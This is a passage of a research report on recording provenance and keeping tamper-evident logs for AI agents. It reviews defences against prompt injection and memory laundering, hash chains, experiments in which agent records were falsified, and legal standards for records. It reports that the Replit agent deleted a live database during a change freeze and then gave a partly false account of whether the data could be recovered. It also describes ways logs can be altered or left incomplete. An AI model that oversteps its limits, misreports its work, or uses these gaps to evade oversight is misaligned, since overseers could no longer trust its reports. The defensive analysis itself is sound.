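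The software then blocks consequential actions that untrusted data could have influenced. This is effective, but a single web page can make everything later in the session untrusted. Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built, reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt and putting in only a name that stands for the text. If the main model needs information from the text, a second model without tools reads it, and the developer can restrict that model's answer to yes or no.

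They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, and GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. With checks, neither it nor Fides fell for any. The shares of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking were as follows:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
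| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Part of the loss came from the model's trouble working with the stand-in names. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now well out of date, so current ones would probably lose less. They would still lose some, because some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which the policy forbids.

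Fides tracks labels while an agent works on a task. Ouyang and Hou object that the labels don't survive when the agent writes to memory, so a developer would have to save them with each entry. The labels also don't guarantee that the content is correct. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an untrusted email could still trick the second model into producing a false or empty summary. The main agent would be safe from the email's instructions, but the summary could be saved in the store, where an overseer might believe it.

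### Binding authority to origin

Louck argues that a record's authority should never depend on its wording or on a judgement about which sources influenced it, because an attacker can manipulate both. In Louck's proposed system, TMA-NM, the software assigns each item an origin based on the channel it arrived through, such as the user's own prompt, an authenticated tool or a web page. Anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, however harmless it looks. A value from an untrusted item can determine a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that particular action.

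Louck compared this with simple versions of the rival approaches, using eight models. The figures are the share of attempts in which the attacker got the harmful action carried out:

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack through laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow labels | 84% | 68% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

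All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. But Louck built the rivals, and two of the results are due largely to how they were built. The version with information-flow labels assumed that memory was clean and gave stored items no label, so it could do no better than no defence. Its result is weak evidence about how a version of Fides that saved its labels would perform. The lineage version trusted an entry whenever its ancestry was unclear, as MemLineage does by default. In a further test on three models, Louck made it refuse in such cases. The success rate of attacks through summarising fell from 78% to zero, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the system now blocked all legitimate actions whose ancestry was unclear.

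Another test used Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. The undefended agent carried out the harmful action in half of 96 trials, and the defended agent in none. The origin labels survived the rewriting because the software kept them in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. Overseers could store other fields, such as the source and the observer, the same way.

### What the proofs assume

Louck also proved three results with a model checker, a program that examines every state a formal model can reach. The model has three memory slots, allows at most two sessions, and requires two confirming sources.

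1. If the decision to act depends on an item's content, or on a lineage link that can be worked out from the content, an attacker can get an untrusted item to cause a consequential action. The checker found the sequence: the agent stores the item, paraphrases it, and acts on it.
2. The same can happen if the software doesn't fix the origin when it writes the item.
3. If the software does fix the origin, and requires the two sources or the user's authorisation, it can't happen in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states.

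To extend the third result to larger systems, Louck had the checker verify that if a state satisfies the security property, no single step from it can break that property. Louck then showed by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. There is not yet a fully mechanised proof that covers systems of every size.

The results depend on assumptions about the world outside the model. The most important is that the software labels every origin correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's output still gets a trusted label. Another assumption is that the attacker cannot give the user's authorisation.

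The two confirming sources have to be independent. If the company's asset register and its backup dashboard both copy from one database, an error in that database will appear in both and look confirmed. In Louck's tests, attackers who controlled two sources with a shared origin succeeded 67% of the time against software that simply counted sources, and never against software that checked for the shared origin. Attackers who controlled two independent sources also succeeded 67% of the time, until Louck required a third.

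The software must also be able to trace a value to the stored item it came from. An agent could assemble a server's address from fragments of several untrusted notes, and Louck acknowledges that the system might not recognise the result as untrusted.

The most serious limit for an overseer is that the guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its answers. If the overseer asks whether the old backups needed approval, the system allows the agent to repeat the web page's claim as long as the source is shown. All three defences track where content came from, so none of them detects that Dana's "probably fine" has become "approved", because the entry does come from Dana.

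### What current systems lack

Few memory systems record enough to support any of this. Wang and colleagues compared seven well-known ones, including Mem0 and MemGPT. All offered at least partial support for tracing how a memory was written and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicts between memories or checked memories against the evidence for them. The systems that did best on those two points track information from outside the memory system while the agent runs. They can show how the agent is using a memory now, but they don't reconstruct the memory's earlier history, and their results are lost when the session ends.

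Developers also have little way of measuring improvement. The survey's catalogue has 25 rows of benchmarks, and none tests the whole chain from evidence through memory to action. Neither of the catalogue's two memory benchmarks tests whether a memory can be traced to its source. Wang and colleagues found the 71 works they surveyed by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that do better.

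Recording the fields takes little time. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, writing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model. Judging how much each source contributed takes more computation, since it can require an extra model call for every entry. But an overseer can make that judgement later, for the few entries that people dispute, if the software saved the inputs at the time.

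## What does tamper protection prove, and what does it leave open?

Saved inputs and pointers help an overseer only if nobody has altered them since the software stored them. Methods for protecting logs are much older than AI agents, and several systems from 2026 apply them to records of what agents do. These methods make a log tamper-evident, which means a later check can expose a changed entry, though they don't prevent the change. They work well and add little overhead. But an entry that was false when the agent wrote it will pass every check.

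### From a hash to a Merkle tree

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a text, like a checksum, but it also resists deliberate forgery because nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 32-byte hash.

A hash chain links the entries in a log. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the usual formula. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

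hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose the deployment agent's log has three entries, and Marco, the contractor, changes the second to hide that the agent deleted too much. A program checks the log by starting from h₀ and recomputing each hash in order. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

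| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after Marco's change | Recomputed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana approved deleting the old backups | 7c1e | The same | 7c1e | Match |
| 2 | The agent deleted all backups | b40a | The agent deleted the old backups | e583 | No match |
| 3 | The agent told Priya the job was done | 19f2 | The same | 6d77 | No match |

The check first fails at entry 2. Marco could replace the stored hash b40a with e583, but the check would then fail at entry 3. If he also replaces 19f2 with 6d77, the whole chain passes, and only someone who kept a copy of 19f2 where Marco can't reach it will notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety screen for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness, because anyone with full control of the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain.

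A digital signature lets someone vouch for the latest hash. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signing 19f2 covers all three entries because that hash depends on all of them.

A trusted timestamp adds a date. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed a way to date files that can be edited without leaving a trace. The owner sends a time-stamping service only the file's hash, so the service never sees the file. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. Each certificate also contains data from the one before. The service can't insert a back-dated certificate into the series because it has already issued the certificates that would have to follow it.

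A Merkle tree makes it much quicker to prove that one entry belongs to a long log. With four entries, the software hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4), then hashes those two results together to get a single root. To check entry 3, an overseer needs the entry, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. They can then recompute the root and compare it with a copy kept elsewhere.

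With a hash tree, each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof that it contains a particular event. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach (2009) report in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes for this proof, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

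Their tree can also prove that today's log still contains yesterday's log, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on both kinds of proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same approach to agents' actions, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

### The cost for an agent's log

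*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording an agent's simulated tool call took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in a plain log, compared with 48 microseconds and 512 bytes in a tamper-protected one. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a bare list, but one processor core still recorded about 44,600 events a second.

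Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with their own logs. On its own, the hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry depends on it. Adding Merkle roots exposed those too. Neither method exposed an attacker who showed different people different versions of the log, because each version was internally consistent. Only a root published elsewhere revealed the mismatch.

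They published their roots on a blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they think this is worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For a company checking its own agent, they recommend a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite. Someone also has to run the checks because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a log that nobody examines is not tamper-evident, whatever its design.

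Developers have been slow to adopt any of this. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the work they surveyed. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, and the other 13 keep no such log.

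### What a passing check proves

Suppose the company sends the root of its Merkle tree to an outside auditor at 6 p.m. on 3 March, and the tree includes the approval entry. If the entry passes the check in April and the hash function is still secure, the entry's wording hasn't changed since 6 p.m. on 3 March. Haber and Stornetta warn that if someone breaks the function, every earlier timestamp comes into doubt. The remedy is to stamp the old certificates again with a newer function before that happens.

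The proof doesn't cover the time before the auditor received the root. If the agent wrote the entry at 10 a.m., someone with enough access had eight hours to rewrite it before then. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) presents a way to protect entries on a machine that an attacker might later take over. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains the method. The machine and a trusted computer start with the same secret key. After each entry, the machine replaces its key with the key's hash and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over at noon finds only the noon key and can't work out the 10 a.m. key from it, so the trusted computer will detect any change to the 10 a.m. entry. Nothing can protect entries written after noon, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

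A hash can't bring back deleted text, which helps when a company has to erase personal details. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that can erase the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks.

In the causal theory's terms, tamper protection covers the middle of the chain from event to overseer. It can show that a stored entry reached the overseer unchanged, but not whether the entry came from the event it describes. If Roger had written down his invented memory of the magic show and had it notarized, the stamp would prove that he hadn't changed his story since, but the story still wouldn't be a memory.

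Integrity gives some indirect support for the first link. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that stamps all its documents every day, long before anyone knows which will turn out to be incriminating, so by the time someone has a motive to falsify one, it is too late. Similarly, if the company committed to the approval entry on 3 March and nobody realised until April that the backups mattered, the overseer can rule out a cover-up in April. But integrity doesn't protect against an honest mistake, or against an agent that had a reason to misreport from the start.

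### A false entry with a valid seal

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain guards against false entries. They added a hash chain to the record of the coding agent aider, then made its harness falsify the record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Careful reading doesn't reliably distinguish altered records from originals either. When Dai and colleagues made one plausible change in each of 115 records, one model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

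It helps more to have something other than the model or its harness record the event. The tests in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) rely on logs of tool calls and snapshots of the system before and after a run instead of the agent's own reports. Dai and colleagues ran another test in which they altered the results of failing software tests so that both the model and its record received a false pass. A separate log of the model's messages didn't reveal the change, because those messages contained the false result too. But the operating system had recorded the exit codes, the numbers programs return to show whether they succeeded, and these exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide.

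Similarly, the chat system could record what Dana wrote, and the backup server could record what the deployment agent deleted. The agent could still write its own note, but the overseer would no longer have to rely on it.

### The Replit database deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows how far an agent's account can differ from other evidence. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin then asked the agent what had happened.

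| What the agent told Lemkin | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| It had run unauthorised commands and deleted the database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database |
| Restoring an earlier version would not work | Lemkin recovered the data |
| It had destroyed months of work | The loss was not permanent, since Lemkin recovered the data |
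| It had panicked when queries came back empty | A log could show the empty queries but not the panic |

The agent was right about the deletion but wrong about the recovery, and it sounded equally confident both times. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found that it was wrong. This seems to contradict Masad, but both can be right if the agent did delete the data and Lemkin could reverse the deletion.

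Tamper protection on the agent's messages would have preserved its false statement about recovery. To test that statement, Lemkin needed information from the database system, such as a list of the versions it could restore. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite the case as a reason to record the command that actually ran, its result, and any human approval. By design, their recorder leaves out the model's reasoning and keeps the result separate from the agent's interpretation of it.

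An agent's confession deserves as much caution as its denial. Part of the Replit agent's apology was false, though it may have seemed credible because it was so damaging to the agent. If Lemkin had believed all of it, he might have given up on data he could recover.

### An action with no entry

A log can pass its checks and still be incomplete, either because software lost some entries or because nothing ever recorded them. Sequence numbers can reveal lost entries. If a log goes from entry 56 to entry 58, entry 57 is missing. But if the last ten entries disappear, the remaining entries still form a valid chain with no gap in the numbering. The overseer therefore needs to get the number of entries and the latest hash from a source outside the log.

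Shaw shows that an ordinary crash can lose entries from a hash chain without causing the chain to fail verification. The experiments used a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and records the decision in a hash chain. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still passed. An agent could have issued a refund based on one of those decisions, and an auditor would have found no sign that anyone allowed it.

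The remedy is to save the record before giving the answer, and to give no answer if saving fails. Shaw tested this design in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks. Among 155,946 requests, no decision that reached the agent's software was missing from the log. But the design reduced speed, and one customer's agents could get only about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long.

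With this design, the log can instead contain permissions that the agent never used. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer although the service had recorded a decision, and 4,548 decisions arrived too late. An entry showing that the service allowed the agent to delete the backups therefore doesn't prove that the agent deleted them. The overseer needs the backup server's record to confirm the deletion.

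No design of this kind helps if an action never passes through the service. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway lists four. Zhao also proves that a log written only by the party under investigation cannot establish that all of that party's actions followed a rule. For example, an agent might send two approved emails and log both, or it might also send a third without approval and leave it out of the log. The log, including its hashes and signatures, would be identical in both cases, so no test of the log could tell them apart.

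It is easier to prove that the agent broke the rule. One unapproved email is enough if the overseer also has a complete list of approvals from an independent source.

Gaps like this occur without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model asked for several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, replies were missing from 19 of 28 records in one set of runs, though each record looked complete.

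Finding the gaps depended on a second record, kept by a separate program that logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. Comparing the two records reveals events missing from the harness's record and entries for events that never happened. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

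Another model that knew the method's rules managed to add false material all 35 times it reused a genuine sentence from the record, though a small change to the rules later stopped this. The method also works by matching pieces of text, which suits a transcript better than a memory entry in a model's own words. An overseer could use the second record to find what Dana wrote, but would still have to judge whether "approved" was a fair summary.

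Whoever runs the second writer could falsify its record as well. For model calls, the model provider may have its own copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched exactly. An overseer who suspects the company itself, and not just its agent, should ask for these copies.

### A valid signature from the wrong person

A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not who, so a signature made with the team's shared key doesn't identify the writer. If the agent's machine holds the key, anyone who takes over the machine can sign as the agent. In Zhao's example, the gateway shows which account sent the fourth email, but people use that account too, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent it.

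Giving each agent and person a separate key narrows down who could have written an entry. Keeping the log's keys away from the agent also helps. In aiAuthZ, the machine that runs the agent holds no keys, and a service elsewhere writes the log. An attacker who takes over the agent can still request harmful actions, but can't forge the service's entries about them.

Approvals need particular care because agents often record the approvals for their own actions. Suppose the agent's chat window logs that Dana clicked "Approve". The only evidence of the click is a record written by the agent's own software. Zhao recommends having a separate authorisation server record each approval, along with the exact details of the action it covers. If Dana approved deleting one named folder, the server's record can't later serve as permission to delete a different one. Even then, the record shows only that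 someone signed in as Dana gave the approval, not that she read the request carefully.

### A late entry with an honest date

A timestamp shows the latest time at which someone could have written an entry. It doesn't show when the event happened, or how long afterwards the agent wrote about it. Suppose the agent forgets to record Dana's approval and adds the entry on 6 March, only after Priya questions the deletion of the backups. If the entry dates the approval to 3 March and has a 6 March timestamp, it still passes every check. An overseer should therefore compare the date in the text with the timestamp and ask about any gap.

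An agent might also write and timestamp the entry "I verified the new copies" before it has verified anything. Haber and Stornetta accept that if time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against back-dating. They suggest making the stamp part of the event. In their example, a telephone switch can't connect a call without data from the previous call, and it passes new data to the next one, which fixes each call's place in the order.

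A harness could treat an agent's actions the same way. It would record the request to delete the backups in the chain before carrying it out, and record the server's response before allowing the next action. If the chat system's messages went into the same chain as they arrived, the overseer could tell from the order of entries whether Dana approved the deletion before or after it happened, even if the two systems' clocks disagreed.

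Frequently publishing the latest root outside the system limits how much of the recent record anyone can rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, at one event a second, publishing a root every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes of the record exposed and costs 23 cents per 100,000 events. Publishing every ten events reduces the exposed period to ten seconds but raises the cost to about $23.

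None of this works for an approval that no system recorded, such as a spoken yes in the corridor. Before an irreversible action, the agent should ask Dana to confirm in writing.

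## When do courts and AI laws let a record stand in for recollection?

Even if Dana confirms her approval in writing, she may have forgotten it by the time anyone investigates. Courts often hear from witnesses in this position. US federal courts apply one rule when the document revives the witness's memory and another when it has to replace that memory. These rules don't cover an AI agent, because it can't take an oath or testify. But lawyers can offer the agent's records as evidence, and an overseer can borrow the courts' tests for an internal inquiry.

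### Reviving a memory and replacing one

Suppose the dispute over the backups reaches a court in September. Dana says she can't remember whether she approved the deletion, and a lawyer shows her the agent's entry. If the entry reminds her of the conversation, she testifies from memory. Her testimony is then the evidence and the entry is only a reminder, so it doesn't matter who wrote the entry or when, or whether it is accurate.

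Federal Rule of Evidence 612 covers prompts like this. The American Bar Association points out that the rule assumes lawyers may refresh a witness's memory but never expressly permits it. The rule gives the opposing side the right to see the document and question the witness about it. If Dana read the entry before the hearing instead, the opposing side has these rights only if the court decides that justice requires it, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Rule 612*.

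These rights matter because a prompt can also create a memory, as the shopping-mall study showed. A lawyer who has seen the entry can check whether Dana recalls anything that wasn't in it.

If the entry doesn't bring anything back, a lawyer may want the court to hear a record instead. The usual obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which in law means a statement from outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. (An entry offered only to explain why the agent acted isn't hearsay, since its truth doesn't matter for that purpose.) Rule 803(5) makes an exception for "recorded recollection". Babcock (2016) quotes its three conditions, which amount to this:

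- The record is about something the witness once knew but can't now recall well enough to testify about fully and accurately.
- The witness made or adopted the record when the matter was fresh in their memory.
- The record accurately reflects what the witness knew.

The lawyer may then read the record aloud, but only the opposing side can have the document itself admitted as an exhibit. The agent's entry would fail the second condition unless Dana had confirmed it at the time. A note she wrote herself that afternoon would be more likely to qualify.

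### How the rule compares with the causal theory

When a prompt revives a witness's memory, Martin and Deutscher would count the result as remembering. A witness who needs the record read out is more like the diarist in their example, who forgets a fact and relearns it from the diary. Courts still accept the record in that case, on conditions that partly match those of the causal theory of memory.

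| The causal theory requires | Rule 803(5) requires | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The person experienced the event | The witness once had first-hand knowledge of the matter | Hardly at all |
| The experience helped to produce a lasting state | The witness made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh | The law is looser, because someone else may have written the record |
| That state helps to produce the present account | The witness can't recall the matter fully | The law is looser, because the witness need not retain anything |
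| The account is accurate about the event | The record accurately reflects what the witness knew | The law is looser, because the witness may have been mistaken at the time |

The option to adopt a record is the most useful of these differences for an overseer. Suppose Priya overhears Dana's approval and writes it down, and Dana reads the note an hour later and agrees with it. The wording came from Priya, so a causal theorist would hesitate to call the note a product of Dana's experience. A court can still treat it as Dana's because she checked it while her memory was fresh. An agent could get the same benefit by showing Dana its entry right away and asking whether it is correct. She could then object that she had said "probably fine", not "approved".

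The freshness requirement needs some adjustment for an agent. A person's memory fades, so a note from the same afternoon is usually better than one from June. But a model can read Dana's message as well in June as in March, because a saved transcript doesn't fade. For an agent, the test is whether the model had the message in its input when it wrote the entry.

The third condition is awkward even for people, because someone has to show that the record reflects what the witness once knew but has forgotten. In practice, a witness may testify that they remember taking care over the note, or that they never sign a statement without checking it. Under North Carolina's version of the rule, a court can't admit the record under this exception if the witness recants or denies it, according to the UNC School of Government's *Recorded Recollection [Rule 803(5)]* (2023).

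An agent can't vouch for its notes in this way because a new session has no recollection of writing them. The overseer needs the saved input from the original session instead.

The law is stricter than the causal theory in one respect, since it requires the witness to have partly forgotten. The drafters conceded that forgetting does not make the record more accurate. According to their explanation, reproduced in a presentation by the IADC, an association of defence lawyers, they feared that parties would otherwise rely on statements carefully prepared for litigation with the help of lawyers and investigators. Overseers have a similar reason to prefer a note the agent made for its own work over an account it wrote after learning of an inquiry.

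### Records that nobody remembers making

A warehouse clerk who logs 200 deliveries a day won't remember any particular one and may not remember logging it. Rule 803(6) therefore admits regular business records without requiring anyone to recall what they describe. The record must have been made at or near the time of the event, by someone with knowledge of it or from information that person supplied. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A records custodian or another qualified person confirms this in court or in a written certificate. The opposing side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

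The Supreme Court limited this route in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After an accident at a railway crossing, the train's driver gave the railway a statement and died before the trial. The railway argued that it regularly took such statements, but the Court held that their main use was in litigation, not in running trains. An approval entry the agent added on 6 March, after Priya questioned the deletion, would be suspect for the same reason, while an entry it made on 3 March as part of its normal routine would not.

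No person writes an automatic log, so the hearsay rule usually doesn't apply to it. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. An agent had noted the GPS coordinates, and Google Earth placed a labelled marker at those coordinates, on the US side. A federal appeals court held that the marker wasn't hearsay, because a program had placed it automatically. The court was still concerned with whether the program placed markers accurately.

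Rule 901(b)(9) addresses that concern. It lets a party authenticate a result by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that it produces accurate results. The standard is low because the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. An overseer should also ask how accurate the process is for the kind of entry in dispute, since even the store that always reports "tests passed" has high overall accuracy.

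Two newer rules, in force since December 2017, let a qualified person certify electronic evidence in writing instead of appearing as a witness. Under Rule 902(13), the person certifies that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the person certifies that the particular copy matches the original, usually by comparing their hashes. The opposing side can still argue that the original was false.

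The law uses both kinds of assurance that divide causal theorists from simulationists. Recorded recollection depends mainly on evidence about one record, while Rules 901(b)(9) and 902(13) depend mainly on evidence about a process. Business records need some of each. Lawyers can also combine routes. To prove what Dana wrote, for example, they might certify that the chat system stores messages accurately and that the exported copy matches the original, then call Dana to explain what she meant.

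### Proposed Rule 707

Showing that software works properly is much less reassuring when a language model concludes from a long conversation that someone gave permission than when a GPS program converts coordinates into a position on a map. Proposed Rule 707 would address part of this problem. According to Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the published draft covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony.

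The machine's output would then also have to meet Rule 702's standards, which include sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last requirement matters because a generally reliable method can still go wrong in a particular case. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafting committee's example, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

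Rule 707 is not in force. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it for comment in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed, and comments closed in February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send it to the next stage. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that in August the committee was still gathering views and planned a small conference on the draft for the fall.

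The American Bar Association opposes the rule, arguing that the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics fear that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that parties can already do so, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would describe the rule's target more precisely. Another law professor, Edward Imwinkelried, wants to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). The *Texas Law Review* essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal using a sample of court opinions.

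The draft rule would probably not cover most entries in an agent's memory store, even if the committee adopted it. "The old backups were redundant" might count as an expert judgement, but "Dana approved deleting the old backups" reports an event. The rule would therefore do little about a model that recorded "probably fine" as "approved".

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to produce and keep logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and it doesn't decide when a court may rely on a record. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and safety-related AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The deployment agent would probably be in neither group, but an agent that screens job applications would be high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment.

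| Article | Who must act | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | The same |

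The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a system to be able to log events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

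That list contains some provenance, since an investigator could use it to connect a match to its input and to the people who checked it. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". None of the three articles expressly requires tamper protection or a history of how each record came about. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirement, in Article 15, might cover an attack on the logs, but it concerns the whole system's security. A provider could plausibly argue that an ordinary log file, which an administrator can edit, is enough.

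The duties also may not cover the memory store at all. They concern events that the system records automatically, and a note that a model writes isn't obviously that kind of log. If the screening agent writes "applicant withdrew" and a consolidation step later deletes the note, the articles don't clearly require anyone to have kept it.

The six-month minimum is also short. An applicant whom the agent rejected in March might not complain until October, when the company could already have deleted the logs. Providers must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, but it describes how the system works, not what it did to one applicant. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that other laws, especially on personal data, can change the six-month minimum, and that financial institutions keep the logs under their own sector's rules.

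### New dates and unfinished standards

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling its screening agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the logging requirements, although replacing the underlying model might well end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For AI in products, the European Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

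The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a provider to retain all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the Office acts in time, such an order could save logs for investigators that the provider would otherwise delete after six months.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Two of them concern logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, in *Two standards, one architecture*. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, less than six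 months before the first logging duties begin.

The other, prEN 18229-1, is a European draft that refers to the international standard and is meant to help companies comply with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the version sent out for comment in May, has separate clauses on storage and retention and on log protection, so it covers integrity more fully than Articles 12, 19 and 26 do. But the contents list places both clauses on a single page, so they can hardly specify in detail how to prevent or detect changes to logs.

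## How can an overseer tell whether a record shaped what the agent did?

A record that satisfies a court can show that Dana approved the deletion on 3 March, but that doesn't mean the agent deleted the backups on 5 March because she had approved. To explain the deletion, an overseer needs a second causal link, from the record to the action, and even an authentic record can lack it.

A complete account of the evidence doesn't show whether a record shaped what the agent did. Wang and colleagues point out that agents can act in different ways and still leave the same map of which evidence supports which claim. Suppose one agent reads Dana's message before deleting the backups and another reads it afterwards. In both cases, her message supports the claim that the deletion was allowed, but only the first agent could have acted on it.

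### From the store to the model's input

An entry's presence in the store when the agent acted is the weakest evidence that it influenced the action, because agents read only a small part of what they keep. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) measured how often a search found the stored records that a question required. In one set of long conversations, with about 487 records in the store, the search never found 54% of the required records. The figure was 67% in another set and 28% in the memory product Mem0.

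A log showing that a search returned the entry before the deletion is better evidence. But the harness may shorten the results before passing them to the model, so the overseer should look for the entry in the saved prompt.

Even a record in the agent's prompt may have no effect on what it does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent frameworks with 13 models. The agents received step-by-step records of earlier successes, short lessons drawn from past attempts, or both. Emptying the step-by-step records or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually made the agents do much worse, but doing the same to the lessons often made little difference.

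One framework supplied only lessons. Removing them lowered the agent's success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with meaningless characters barely lowered it. Having some text there seems to have helped, regardless of its content. This resembles the case of Roger and the hypnotist, in which the magic show left Roger suggestible but didn't supply the content of his account. An overseer who only removed the lessons would have wrongly concluded that the agent was following them.

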